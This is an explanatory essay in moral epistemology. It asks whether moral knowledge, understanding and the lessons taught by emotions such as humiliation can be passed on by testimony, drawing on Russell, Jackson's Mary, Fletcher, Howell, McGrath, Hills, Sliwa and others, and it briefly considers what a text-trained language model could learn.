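# Moral testimony and whether what emotions teach can be learned from description

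## The question: can a lesson learned by feeling be passed on in words?

Moral testimony is telling someone that something is right, wrong, good or bad. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can gain moral knowledge that way. Feeling hurt, ashamed or frightened seems to teach people some of what they know about right and wrong, including which kinds of act do harm, how much harm they do, and whom to trust. A narrower question within the dispute is whether people can pass that knowledge on to someone who never had the feeling.

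Suppose Ana is presenting a budget to her department. The evening before, she told a colleague in confidence that she was unsure of one of the figures. Halfway through her talk, the colleague repeats this to the room, imitating her voice, and people laugh. Ana goes red, loses her place and sits down early. Over the next few days, she comes to believe that the colleague did something wrong, that it was much worse than teasing, and that she should never confide in this person again. She also remembers that one woman at the table did not laugh, and trusts her more for it.

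Ana writes all this down in two careful pages and gives them to her friend Ben, who is about to join the department. Nobody has ever humiliated Ben, which is unusual but makes the case simpler. He reads the pages and believes every word. What does Ben now know?

### Learning from someone's word

Ben's reliance on Ana is not in itself a cause for worry. In philosophy, testimony occurs whenever one person tells something to someone else, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*. Most philosophers consider it an important source of knowledge, according to Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, and perhaps the only way to get anything like the breadth of knowledge people think they have.

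They do argue about the conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main camps. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons can't themselves come from testimony. Non-reductionists hold that a hearer is entitled to believe what people say unless something counts against it. Ben meets both camps' conditions. He has known Ana for years, has often checked what she told him and found it true, and has no reason to doubt her now. If he still fails to learn something from her pages, it is not because she is an unreliable source.

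Taking someone's word for a moral claim seems different, as an example in Fletcher's *Moral Testimony* (2016) shows. You have tickets to a boxing match but don't know where the stadium is. A friend tells you it is on 21st street, so you set off. Then she asks what you are going to see, and when you tell her, she says that watching boxing is morally wrong. You take her to be reliable, so you go back to your hotel. Trusting her about the stadium's location is ordinary, but trusting her that watching boxing is wrong seems off, and it is hard to say why.

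Fletcher distinguishes two kinds of content in moral testimony to isolate what is odd about relying on it. Testimony with pure moral content states a moral fact without giving a ground for it, such as "stealing is wrong". Testimony with impure content either states a morally relevant descriptive fact, such as "animals raised in cages experience pain", or offers such a fact as the ground of a moral one, as in "capital punishment is wrong because it fails to deter". People generally don't mind relying on a vet to tell them whether caged animals suffer.

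The content alone doesn't settle the matter, though, because a hearer can put a pure moral statement to an impure use. In Fletcher's example, you and I both think that eating fish is wrong if fish feel pain, and I know you to be an expert on which creatures feel pain. You tell me only that eating fish is wrong. I can infer that fish feel pain, and then reach the moral conclusion for myself. The troubling cases are therefore those of pure moral deference, in which someone forms a moral judgment solely because another person said so, with no reasons given and no gap in the hearer's non-moral information for the speaker's word to fill. (Pessimists think there is something wrong with doing this; optimists think there is not.)

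Very little of what Ana wrote is pure in this sense. "What he did was wrong" is pure if Ben reads it alone, but she also tells him about the confidence, the imitated voice and the laughter, which are grounds. Other sentences, such as "He humiliated me", are hard to classify because they use thick moral words, which describe and evaluate at once. Philosophers dispute whether such words allow a clean split between the moral and the non-moral, so Fletcher deliberately uses only thin ones such as "wrong" and "good".

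So the dispute over pure deference covers only a small part of Ben's situation. Ana has given him her reasons, but he may still lack something she has.

### Acquaintance and description

Most later writers approach this question using a distinction drawn by Bertrand Russell. In *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description*, a chapter of his *Problems of Philosophy* (1912), he considers the colour of his table. He can say that it is brown and rather dark. Both statements are truths about the colour, but neither makes him know the colour itself any better than he did when he saw it. Seeing it gives him acquaintance, which is direct awareness of a thing without inference. Knowledge by description is knowing that exactly one thing fits a phrase of the form "the so-and-so". People who never met Bismarck know of him in this way, as the first Chancellor of the German Empire.

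Russell also counts people's direct awareness of their own pleasures, pains and desires as acquaintance. They know other minds only by description. Ana is therefore acquainted with her humiliation, while Ben knows it as "the feeling Ana had when the colleague mimicked her". This is real knowledge, and Ben can learn any number of truths about the very feeling Ana had. Russell thought description was important chiefly because it lets people know things beyond the narrow range of their private experience.

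But he also held that a person can understand a statement only if they are acquainted with every element in it. Ben can make sense of Ana's pages because he has felt his face go hot, heard people laugh, and wanted to leave a room. The fewer of these experiences he had, the less clear it would be what the word "humiliation" could mean to him.

### Mary and the black-and-white room

*Epiphenomenal Qualia* (Jackson, 1982) contains the best-known test of the gap between knowing the truths about an experience and having it. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, learning about the world from a black-and-white television. She specialises in the neurophysiology of vision and acquires all the physical information there is about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something when she was let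 out and saw colour. Since she already had all the physical information, he concluded that some information is not physical, and that physicalism, the doctrine that the world is entirely physical, is false.

Jackson's example is about colour, but he meant the point to apply more widely. His list of what physical information leaves out includes the hurtfulness of pains and "pangs of jealousy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* quotes an older, similar example about emotion from Herbert Feigl, who in 1958 imagined a Martian who feels no compassion or piety watching humans commemorate the armistice. The Martian can predict every word and gesture of the ceremony, but Feigl asked whether it could know what was going on.

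In one survey that the encyclopedia cites, 82% of respondents said that Mary, in her room, would not know what it is like to see red. A few philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, argue that someone with truly complete physical knowledge could work it out, and that we underestimate how much "complete" means. The main disagreement is over what kind of thing Mary gains when she sees red, and there are four main answers.

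Jackson's own answer was that Mary learns a new fact, a truth about seeing red that was missing from everything she had studied. If humiliation is like that, Ana knows a truth that Ben doesn't, and the question is whether any sentence could state it to him.

David Lewis denied that Mary gains any information. His example in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983) is Vegemite, the yeast spread. Knowing what Vegemite tastes like is being able to recognise the taste, to imagine it, and to predict by imagining it whether you would want a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Lewis saw no mystery in the fact that lessons don't impart abilities of this kind. On this reading, Ana's pages could leave out no truth and Ben would still be unable to do some things that Ana can. Brian Loar's objection seems the hardest to answer. He points out that what Mary learns can be part of an "if" sentence,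 such as "if seeing red is like this, then it is not like that", and an ability cannot.

Earl Conee answered that Mary gains acquaintance, in a sense close to Russell's. She already knew every truth about the quality of red experience, and now she becomes acquainted with the quality itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* compares this to getting to know a city by visiting it. It also reports the worry that Conee's answer is trivial if "acquaintance" just means having the experience, because nobody denied that Mary has a new experience.

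The remaining answer, popular among physicalists, is that Mary comes to know an old fact in a new way. Someone can know that the morning star is a planet without knowing that the evening star is, although both names refer to Venus and there is only one fact. Likewise, Mary can now think about facts she already knew using a concept of red formed from her own experience. On this view, Ben would know the same facts about humiliation as Ana, but through a concept borrowed from what other people say. Critics reply that the two names refer to Venus through different features of it, so the new concept of red may also need a new feature to refer through, a non-physical one, which would bring back Jackson's conclusion.

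Jackson gave up the argument in the late 1990s and became a physicalist. The four readings still matter, because they answer a question about knowledge that arises whether or not physicalism is true.

Ben's case differs from Mary's in three ways. He has only two pages to learn from, while she has the whole of science. But Ana can write "I wanted to disappear", whereas Mary's lessons contain no irreducibly mental vocabulary, which is roughly what makes them "physical". Ben has also presumably been embarrassed before, while Mary has never seen any colour.

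Cath (2024), in *Knowing What It Is Like*, starts from two plausible ideas that are in tension. One is that you know what something is like only if you have been through it. The other is that you know what it is like only if you know an answer to the question "what is it like?" But answers are the sort of thing people can pass on. Cath resolves this by grading the knowledge. Someone who has been to war can have gold knowledge of what war is like, while someone who has only read about it has bronze. An ambulance officer who has never been to war, but has dealt with people in shock and seen terrible injuries, can have silver knowledge by using those memories to imagine what a soldier describes. *Knowing what it's like*, a 2023 paper by Lee, likewise argues that such knowledge runs from approximate to exact, so that even a person who has never tasted Vegemite has some knowledge of what tasting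 it is like.

Ben might also be humiliated one day and fail to connect the feeling with what he read, because having a feeling doesn't guarantee knowing that it is the one somebody else described. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, Martine Nida-Rümelin's variant of Mary, called Marianna. She first leaves her black-and-white surroundings for rooms full of arbitrarily coloured chairs and abstract paintings. She now has experiences of blue, but she can't tell which of her new colours other people see when they look at the sky.

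### What an emotion could be informing anyone of

All this would matter little to ethics if Ana's humiliation were like a headache, an unpleasant event that gave her no information about her colleague. Treating an emotion as informative means supposing that it responds to something beyond itself, so that having it gives a person some reason to believe the thing is there. Fear, for example, fits danger, but it can misfire, as when someone panics at a harmless spider. That it can be wrong is part of why it looks like a source of information.

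Fletcher similarly describes moral sentiments such as anger, guilt and resentment. They respond to apparent features of their object, as when someone resents a person for not doing a share of the work. They also seem merited to the person who has them. Someone who feels disgust at another's discriminatory behaviour thinks the behaviour calls for that feeling, and treats the feeling as evidence that the behaviour is wrong. This leaves open how often such feelings are right. Ana might be oversensitive, or the colleague might have meant the joke kindly and misjudged it.

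Ana's feeling may have given her two kinds of information. First, it may have alerted her to the colleague's readiness to use something told in confidence to get a laugh. Once she has noticed this, she can write it down, and Ben needs no special experience to understand her. Second, what the feeling was like may have taught her something about how bad such treatment is. Mary's story is relevant to this second kind of information, but hardly to the first.

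### A learner with nothing but the pages

Ben can draw on his own body and childhood when he reads Ana's account. A language model learns mainly by predicting human writing, which includes many accounts like Ana's, and people ask it the questions those accounts address, such as whether an act was wrong, how serious it was, and whether to trust someone again. The model could in principle learn Ana's whole lesson if the words contain all of it. But if part of the lesson requires a feeling, the model may lack that part however much it reads, and its fluent answers would not reveal the gap. Russell's principle raises a harder problem for the model than for Ben, because it is not obvious what, if anything, a text-trained model is acquainted with.

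In 1983 Lewis used something close to this learner as an illustration. He described a machine that combines two faculties, "rather like a clock radio". One is that of a smart data bank, which can take in what people tell it, store it, reason with it and answer questions. The other is that of a pattern-recognising device, which makes a template when exposed to a pattern and applies it to later patterns. The combined machine need not be able to make templates from stored descriptions of patterns it has never met. If it has a full description but no template, Lewis wrote, it lacks an ability but doesn't lack information, though he added in brackets that it lacks the information in usable form. That is a large concession, because a usable form of Ana's lesson, which Ben or a language model may lack, could be most of what people wanted from the lesson.

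### Five things Ben might receive

"Has Ben learned what Ana learned?" is too coarse a question, because an emotion might teach several things and some of them could survive the trip onto paper when others do not. There are at least these five:

1. The verdict: that the colleague acted wrongly, and is not to be trusted with a confidence. It fits in a sentence, and Ben could accept it without knowing anything else about the meeting.
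2. The reasons. Ana can list what made the act wrong, and Ben can repeat the list. Grasping why those facts make it wrong, well enough to judge the next case when the details differ and Ana isn't there to ask, may take more than repeating it.
3. The weight, or how much the wrong matters beside other things. Ana can write that she would sooner have lost a month's pay. Ben then knows where she ranks it. Whether it counts for that much when he himself is deciding something is another matter.
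4. A grasp of what badness is. Perhaps Ana, while the room laughed, met the badness of the thing directly, as Mary met red, and perhaps Ben only knows that it was bad. This is the item for which the colour analogy was made, and also the one whose existence is most open to doubt.
5. The pull to act. Ana now goes quiet when the colleague walks in, and she would speak up if he did it to someone else. Ben might agree with every line of her two pages and, on his first Friday in the department, tell the colleague over a drink which parts of the new job he is afraid he can't do.

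## Whether moral knowledge can be had on another's word

Of the five things Ana might pass on, the verdict looks the easiest. We can isolate it by changing the story so that Ben has watched a recording of the meeting and knows about the confidence, but can't decide whether the colleague wronged Ana or only teased her. He asks Ana, who says "It was wrong" and gives no reasons, and he believes her. This is pure moral deference, because he learns nothing new from her about what happened.

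Nobody would question taking another person's word for the address of an office. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) uses an imaginary phone app to contrast this kind of trust with trust in moral testimony. People already use phone maps to find restaurants, and that seems reasonable. Suppose the same company released an app for moral questions, so that someone weighing a tasty steak against an animal's suffering could type in the question and get the answer. Howell thinks there would be something wrong with relying on the app, even if its users knew it to be reliable.

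Philosophers call this difference the asymmetry between moral and non-moral deference. It appears even when a person defers to their own past beliefs. If Howell lost his memory and learned that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie, he should probably believe it again. If he lost his moral beliefs and learned that he used to think abortion wrong, it would seem odd for him to believe it again for that reason.

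Relying on someone else's moral judgment is more troubling in some cases than in others. Asking a priest whether to lie to your parents is somewhat troubling, although if he shares your values, he may only be weighing honesty against honouring your parents for you. Howell finds it most troubling when someone asks the priest what to value. Ben's case is nearer the milder end, since he already thinks it wrong to betray people and is unsure only whether this was a betrayal.

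A pessimist doesn't have to forbid any of these. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, defends a moderate pessimism on which moral deference is "guilty until proven innocent". Convenience is a good enough reason to let a friend work out the tip, but not to let her work out whether a war is just.

Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, adds that it matters how long the deference lasts. He could rely on someone's word about the mating habits of arctic foxes for twenty years, but he would find it somewhat disappointing if, after twenty years, that person's word were still his only ground for thinking it wrong to hunt the foxes to extinction. Knutzen suspects that optimism has seemed easy to defend because optimists' best examples are of people who defer once, in a hurry, and can think the matter over later.

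### Unavailable or unusable

Pessimism about moral testimony comes in two forms, which Robert Hopkins named. On an unavailability view, moral testimony never gives the hearer knowledge. Ben may form a true belief, but he doesn't know that the colleague acted wrongly. On an unusability view, Ben can get the knowledge, but some further norm makes it illegitimate for him to use it.

The second view can sound paradoxical, because it is hard to see what could be wrong with using something you know. Fileva offers a helpful parallel in which a journal asks her to review a manuscript she is qualified to judge, and she learns that the other reviewer is even better qualified. Adopting the other reviewer's verdict might well make hers more accurate but would still be inappropriate, because the journal asked for her judgement.

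Hopkins thinks unusability is a better option for the pessimist than unavailability. He rejects five unavailability accounts and argues that any other will fail too. He proposes a norm that people should grasp for themselves the moral reasons behind a moral view, but he leaves open whether pessimism is correct.

Hills (2013), in a survey also called *Moral Testimony*, reviews several arguments for unavailability, and they are weaker than one might expect. One is that nobody has any moral knowledge to pass on. But then the sensible response would be to stop making moral judgements, and people who refuse to defer keep making them. They think it important to make up their own minds. Another argument is that moral knowledge is a skill, like swimming, which no one can learn from an explanation. Some of it surely is (being kind without being patronising takes practice), but "I should be kind, not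 patronising" is an ordinary statement, and it isn't clear why a person couldn't learn it by hearing it. A third argument is that nobody really understands a moral claim without knowing why it is true. Hills answers that she can understand "that remark was unkind" without knowing what made it so.

General theories of testimony also fail to support the view that moral knowledge is unavailable through testimony. McShane (2019), in *Against Epistemic Pessimism about Moral Testimony*, argues that every major current account of how testimony supports belief, reductionist or non-reductionist, gives reason to think that moral testimony works in principle like any other kind. A pessimist who denies that testimony can provide moral knowledge therefore needs a reason specific to morality.

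### McGrath's puzzle

Sarah McGrath turned the asymmetry into a problem for moral realism, the view that there are moral facts and that they don't depend on what anyone thinks. In *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), she explained the oddness of deferring by the difficulty of identifying moral experts. By the time of *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), she thought this was only part of the explanation. Davia and Palmira (2015), in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, set out the resulting puzzle as an argument with three premises:

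1. If moral realism is true, there are moral experts.
2. If there are moral experts, deferring to them should not be suspicious.
3. Moral deference does seem suspicious.

One argument that moral realism is false compares two cases of trusting an expert. Luc asks a geography expert where Tartu is and believes her when she says Estonia. John asks someone he regards as a moral expert whether he may eat meat, and believes her when she says yes. John's trust seems stranger than Luc's. But if there are moral facts about eating meat, as there are facts about where Tartu is, some people should be better placed than others to find them out, and John's trust should seem no stranger. Emotivists, who think that moral judgements express feelings and don't state facts, can easily explain the difference because, on their view, the supposed moral expert has no fact to report.

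Davia and Palmira point out that the argument is a problem for anyone who thinks the answer to a moral question doesn't depend on whom you ask, not just for realists. That includes Christine Korsgaard, who derives morality from what it takes to be an agent at all and doesn't regard herself as a realist.

Davia and Palmira's own solution starts from how much McGrath has to exclude to get a pure case. John must not be more biased or tired than his adviser, or less informed about farming. Once he is her equal in these respects, he is deferring to a peer, which would be odd on many subjects. This is ingenious, but it fits Howell's app less well than it fits John. The app is by stipulation a much better judge than its user, so the unease about it remains.

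A realist who accepts Hopkins's unusability view can give a simpler reply by rejecting the second premise. Experts could exist and pass on what they know, even if some ideal of how people should reach their moral views made relying on them second best.

McGrath came to defend moral knowledge by testimony. The working hypothesis of her book *Moral Knowledge* (2019) is that people can get moral knowledge in any of the ways they get ordinary empirical knowledge. Ceri (2023), reviewing the book, describes what McGrath calls the Moral Inheritance View, according to which children take their earliest moral beliefs from the adults around them. A child knows that hitting is wrong if the adults know it, are reliable, and have given her no reason to distrust them. She may be unable to defend the belief. McGrath thinks this is no objection, because in other areas people can be justified in believing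 something without being able to justify it to anyone, and she sees no reason to set a higher standard for morality.

The alternative would leave very few people with moral knowledge. Phillips (2020), in another review, is convinced by one of McGrath's arguments on this point, that ordinary people can know slavery is wrong without the systematic reflection philosophers recommend. Ceri objects that McGrath assumes from the start that there is moral knowledge and gives no criteria for telling which sources of it are reliable.

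### Finding someone to defer to

Ceri's second complaint is an old difficulty. You can check whether a weather forecaster is any good by looking out of the window. McGrath pointed out that nobody has this kind of independent access to the moral facts. To rank people by how often they answer controversial moral questions correctly, you would have to work out the correct answers by your own moral reasoning, and if you can do that, you may not need their testimony.

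Sliwa's *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) replies that controversial questions are a poor test of expertise in any field, because even experts can't be sure who is right about them. We don't choose a doctor by asking whether she can cure cancer, for example. People also trust one another in other fields where they have no independent access to the facts. You can't check someone's eyesight without using your own senses, or their arithmetic without doing arithmetic. And if the lack of an independent check made another person's moral judgement untrustworthy, it would do the same to yours, so it can't explain why you should rely on your own.

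Howell adds that a person can test an adviser on questions she can judge herself, then defer to the adviser on those she can't. She can also ask other people about the adviser, which is how most people come to trust scientists.

Disagreement is harder to dismiss, and Sliwa concedes that it rules out some moral testimony. In an example she takes from Hills, Eleanor believes that eating meat is wrong because a friend says so. Many thoughtful people disagree, and Eleanor would have believed the opposite if she had happened to ask one of them. Sliwa compares her to someone who owns a painting that may be a Monet and finds the experts split. He can't settle the matter by picking one of them. Disagreement may explain what is wrong in Eleanor's case, but it can't be the source of the asymmetry. As Howell observes, almost everyone agrees that torturing people for fun is wrong, and needing to ask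 about that looks worse than needing to ask about meat.

Part of the difficulty comes from treating moral expertise as a single ability. Driver (2013), in *Moral Expertise*, models it on expertise in a language, and separates skill in judging, skill in acting and skill in analysis. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, explains the comparison by noting that one person may speak a language fluently, another may know its grammar, and a third may write good poems in it, though none of these abilities guarantees the others. But Cholbi argues that a moral expert has to know the correct moral theory, so that if utilitarianism is true, only a utilitarian could be one. If Driver is right that expert judgement is largely automatic, this seems too strict, because someone could judge well without knowing the theory, just as she could speak good French without being able to explain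 the subjunctive.

Ben needs very little of this anyway. Hills remarks that a hearer only needs someone who is right about this question, not about every moral question. Ana may not be that person. Sliwa gives two reasons for thinking someone else a better judge than oneself, and in Ana's case they conflict. The first is experience. Sliwa compares recognising unfairness to reading X-rays, which takes practice, and Ana has been treated this way while Ben never has. The second is freedom from bias, which Ana may lack as the injured party, so Ben might do well to ask the woman who didn't laugh.

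People also resist the idea of a moral expert more than the idea of an art expert, which is surprising if moral questions have more objective answers than questions of taste. Julia Driver concluded in 2006 that the difference may arise because moral expertise is harder to achieve, and because accepting someone's moral judgement is a more serious step, since people generally regard moral norms as more binding than aesthetic ones. Fileva lists Driver among those who explain the oddness of deference by autonomy, the requirement that each person reach moral judgements independently. But Driver pointed out that a borrowed opinion about a painting raises the same worry, so autonomy doesn't explain why people mind more about morality.

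Howell doubts that deference threatens autonomy. A person can freely decide to ask, and is still free to do right or wrong after hearing the answer.

### The case for deferring

Karen Jones gave optimists one of their best examples in *Second-hand Moral Knowledge* (1999). Peter lives with several women and is sincerely opposed to sexism and racism, but he is bad at spotting either unless it is blatant. When the household considers new members, the women sometimes call a candidate sexist, and Peter can't see why. Even when they point to the evidence, he can't always see it as evidence. Jones thinks he should take their word for it. It may be a long time before he can see it for himself, and in the meantime the women may have to live with the new member.

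Jones drew only a limited conclusion from Peter's case, but Sliwa argues that there is no general problem with moral testimony. She begins with people asking for advice. A couple planning a wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more. A schoolgirl can't tell whether her friends are bullying a new girl or teasing her. They ask someone they trust, and nobody finds this strange. Sliwa points out that people often ask for advice because they distrust their own reflection, which counts against the view that they use advice only as material for it. The couple, for example, would save money if the answer were yes, so they might talk themselves into it if they thought about it longer.

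She then has to explain why some standard examples do seem strange. In one of them, Sam sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether saving the child is worth ruining his new suit. Something is obviously wrong with Sam, but according to Sliwa the problem is that he doesn't know the answer. Given that he doesn't, phoning is the best thing he can do.

Fileva thinks Sliwa therefore faces a dilemma. If the question is easy, needing to ask shows a defect in the person, and if it is controversial, Sliwa admits that the answer isn't reliable. The wedding example suggests that asking can be all right between these extremes, since many moral questions, including Ben's about the colleague, are neither obvious nor the subject of a long-running public dispute. Fileva's other objection is harder to meet. She says that people expect an adult to at least try to reason through a moral question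 before deferring to someone else, but don't expect this for restaurant bills.

In *A Defense of Moral Deference*, Enoch (2014) argues that, other things being equal, people have a moral duty to minimise the chance that they will do wrong. Suppose you have to decide whether to support a war, and you have good reason to think that a friend is more likely than you to judge correctly whether it is just. If you follow your own opinion instead, you knowingly take a greater risk with other people's lives. Enoch concludes that deferring is sometimes admirable and even morally required.

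He nevertheless agrees that there is something "fishy" about it. By Fileva's account, he thinks this is because we expect a moral judgement to be an emotional achievement as well as an intellectual one. Someone who learns from a friend that a war is unjust may be outraged that it is unjust without responding to the particular things that make it so. Fileva objects that people often judge a distant calamity to be terrible without feeling much, and that nobody thinks they judged improperly. Her objection counts against requiring feeling for every moral judgement, but it doesn't show that nothing is missing when the feeling is absent.

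### Knowledge, but no justified mistakes

Harman (2019), in *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far*, agrees with the optimists that a hearer can gain knowledge from a moral verdict offered without reasons. In one example, Kevin, a university teacher, is wondering whether to fail a student who has had trouble at home and hasn't finished the main paper. He emails Lois, a more experienced colleague, who is in a hurry and replies only that it would be wrong to fail him. Harman thinks Kevin can now know that it would be wrong, and she regards gaining moral knowledge this way as an everyday event.

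The limit she proposes is unusual. Normally, any way of gaining knowledge is also a way of making reasonable mistakes. If a dependable friend tells you that the train leaves at six and is wrong for once, your belief is false but justified. By the same reasoning, a dependable person's false moral testimony should sometimes justify a false moral belief, and it seems no one could blame you for acting on a justified belief.

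Together these claims imply that a false moral belief can excuse wrongdoing. Harman denies this because of people like Carl, who belongs to a Mafia family and believes that only loyalty matters morally. Carl thinks it is his duty to kill a shopkeeper who refuses to pay protection money, and he does so. He has thought about morality a reasonable amount and wants to be good. Harman still finds him plainly blameworthy, because he knew he was killing an innocent man for money and didn't care enough about that.

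Harman grants the point about blame but denies that false moral testimony ever justifies belief. A belief's justification depends on all of a person's evidence, and she suggests that ordinary life supplies so much evidence of the moral truth that a false report can never outweigh it. Carl has felt pain, which is evidence that pain is bad. He has plans for his own future, which is evidence that other people's survival matters. She also counts as evidence people's emotional reactions to how others treat them and to how they treat others. Carl has all this evidence but fails to respond to it.

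Harman calls the proposal speculative, and its obvious weakness is that a bad upbringing can corrupt the evidence as well as the beliefs, as when someone grows up feeling guilty about being attracted to people of the same sex. She answers that people from such backgrounds sometimes see through what they were taught, and that their cultures also spread many non-moral falsehoods, such as claims about which race is more intelligent. But the fact that some people see through their upbringing doesn't show that everyone has enough evidence to do so.

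The proposal also depends on the hearer having lived the kind of life Harman describes. Ben has known pain and disappointment, if not humiliation, so he has some experience to weigh against a false verdict. A hearer who had never felt anything would have much less, and Harman's argument gives no reason to think they would be safe from well-supported moral mistakes.

### What the need to defer shows about character

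Even if the hearer gets knowledge from moral testimony, and often does well to accept it, the asymmetry with other testimony still needs explaining. Howell looks for the explanation in the character of the person who asks. Few people would think less of someone for not knowing the way from New York to Boston. But if that person had to ask whether suffering is bad, they would suspect that he lacked the feelings and intuitions through which people normally recognize this, and would see the lack as a flaw in his character.

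Learning a moral truth from someone else may not correct a flaw in a person's character. For Howell, a virtue such as generosity combines belief, feeling and motive, which strengthen one another, and a belief acquired by deference may remain cut off from the other two. Someone could know that he ought to give to the needy and still feel only a selfish pang whenever he did. Howell compares this to learning from an expert that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera and still having no wish to hear it.

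Howell tests this on two invented characters. Urkel has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions. He asks the app whether it is bad to cause pain unnecessarily, and can then argue skillfully from its answer. Ursula has no theory and explains herself badly, but she reliably does the right thing and has appropriate feelings about it. Howell thinks Ursula has something admirable that Urkel lacks, and that nobody is likely to acquire it by deferring.

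Hills replies that other ways of forming moral beliefs can leave those beliefs just as isolated. A person might "just see" that helping the needy is right and not care very much. And trusting someone might be the first step towards a well-integrated character, with the feelings following later. Howell could accept most of this, because he claims only that a person who needs to defer, or who has only deferred, is in a less than ideal condition, even if that person knows exactly what is right. He never claims that deferring is usually wrong, and he allows that young children have to defer to become moral agents.

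### How far the agreement goes

Pessimists and optimists about moral testimony agree more than their labels suggest on whether a hearer can know that an act is wrong on another's word. Howell finds few defenders of the view that deference can't give moral knowledge. Harman notes that Hills and McGrath, who both find something troubling in moral deference, accept that it can. Fileva reports that most pessimists now object on moral grounds and grant that the hearer may be justified, or may even know. Hills's objection, the best known of this kind, is that the hearer won't understand why the act is wrong.

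The agreement holds only if there are moral truths, and it gives Eleanor little help with her question about meat, on which thoughtful people are hopelessly divided. Ben's question isn't so divisive, and he has good reason to trust Ana. If she is right about the colleague, he can know on her word alone that the colleague acted wrongly, though this is only the first of the five things he might have received from her.

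## Whether understanding why something is wrong can be passed on

In her pages, Ana tells Ben that the colleague acted wrongly and why. If she is right and Ben believes her, Ben knows the reason. Hills argued in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that someone can know this and still not understand why the act was wrong.

Hills returns to the example of Eleanor, who took a friend's word that eating meat is wrong. The friend, who has thought hard about the subject, now gives her a reason: modern farming is cruel. Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, quotes Hills's verdict that Eleanor now knows why eating meat is wrong but doesn't really grasp the reason. Eleanor couldn't say whether it applies to fish, or to animals that live in better conditions.

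### Six abilities

By "grasping", Hills means having a set of abilities. Suppose that p is a moral claim and q is the reason it is true. In Ben's case, p is that the colleague wronged Ana, and q is that he exposed a confidence to get a laugh. As Hills restates the definition in her 2013 survey, a person who understands why p correctly believes p, correctly believes that q is the reason, and can usually do six things:

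1. follow another person's explanation of why p;
2. explain it in their own words;
3. work out from q that p is true, or probably true;
4. do the same in a similar case, moving from a slightly different reason to a slightly different conclusion;
5. find the reason q when they have only the conclusion p;
6. find the reason in a similar case when they have only its conclusion.

Hills thinks all six abilities are necessary and suspects that together they are enough. Those that concern similar cases are the hardest to fake. Ben could memorise and rephrase Ana's explanation, but he couldn't memorise answers to cases neither of them has thought of.

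This is also why Hills thinks testimony rarely provides understanding. Ana can give Ben a fact by stating it, but he has to develop an ability by practising.

Hills gives several reasons why the difference matters. Someone who understands will get later cases right and can also justify themselves to other people. *Idealization in Moral Understanding* (Waggoner, 2025) identifies this ability to justify oneself as a large part of the value Hills sees in understanding. If someone asks Ben why he is avoiding the colleague, "Ana told me so" is a poor answer.

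Hills also thinks that good character and morally worthy action depend on understanding. An action has moral worth when a person does the right thing for the reasons that make it right. Kant contrasted a shopkeeper who gives correct change out of duty with one who does it out of self-interest. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him it was right. His motives may be good, but he is responding to the advice and not to what makes honesty right, so his action lacks moral worth. Hills describes a virtuous person as a "moral compass" who responds directly to the reasons that make an action right.

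It doesn't follow that everyone should refuse moral advice, because people who judge badly may do better to find a good adviser and do as they are told. Hills draws an analogy with drinking. A temperate person would have one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop at one shouldn't try to do the same.

In a later paper, *Moral testimony: transmission versus propagation*, Hills (2019) distinguishes two ways of teaching. Transmission is ordinary learning from testimony and gives the learner second-hand knowledge, while propagation gives first-hand knowledge. Ben could learn from Ana's pages in either way. If he accepts her reasons because they are hers, that is transmission. If he thinks them through until he could have reached the verdict without her, that is presumably propagation.

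Taking Ana's word that something is wrong also doesn't make it harder for Ben to understand why later. A blog post, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), points out that someone ignorant of a moral truth has no understanding of it to lose. If anything, it should be easier to work out why something is true after learning that it is.

### Understanding as knowing enough

Sliwa thinks that understanding why an act is wrong is just knowing enough about why it is wrong, so Eleanor differs from Mary only in knowing less. How much is enough depends on the context, in the way that a drawer can count as empty although it contains air.

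Sliwa measures knowledge by how finely a person can distinguish the ways things might be, not by how many sentences they accept. Suppose two people ask why a friend died, and a doctor tells them it was small cell carcinoma, a lung cancer. One is also a doctor, and she can now rule out the other kinds of lung cancer. The other has never heard of those kinds, so he can't. Both believed the same words, but she learned more from them. In the same way, Mary can distinguish crowded stalls from a bad diet or a frightening death, and she knows which of these the animals suffer.

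If this is right, one person can pass understanding on to another, although it may take a lot of talking. Sliwa imagines Eleanor and Mary discussing farming for weeks, until Eleanor knows enough.

Stephen Grimm had already objected to this kind of view. A student, he argued, can accept on trust every line of a mathematical proof, and every statement about how one line depends on another, and still not see why the theorem follows. Sliwa replies that accepting a sentence often gives the hearer less than the speaker knows. The speaker may lack the words, as victims of stalking did before the term became common in the early 1990s. Or the hearer may know that a sentence is true without knowing quite what it means. This reply fits Eleanor, who has only a vague idea of a modern farm, better than it fits Grimm's student, who might know what every line means and still not see how they fit together.

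Sliwa has a better example in Samir, who has a bad feeling about his best friend's new boyfriend and doesn't know whether to say so. He sees that his friend's well-being matters, that they have always been honest with each other, and that speaking up could hurt his friend and damage the friendship. But he can't weigh these things against each other. Someone he trusts tells him that the reasons for honesty are stronger. Sliwa thinks Samir now understands why he should speak, even though he needed help with the step that Hills wants people to take for themselves. Hills could ask whether Samir would be able to weigh the reasons himself in a new case, where the friend is less infatuated or the bad feeling is weaker, and the example doesn't answer that question.

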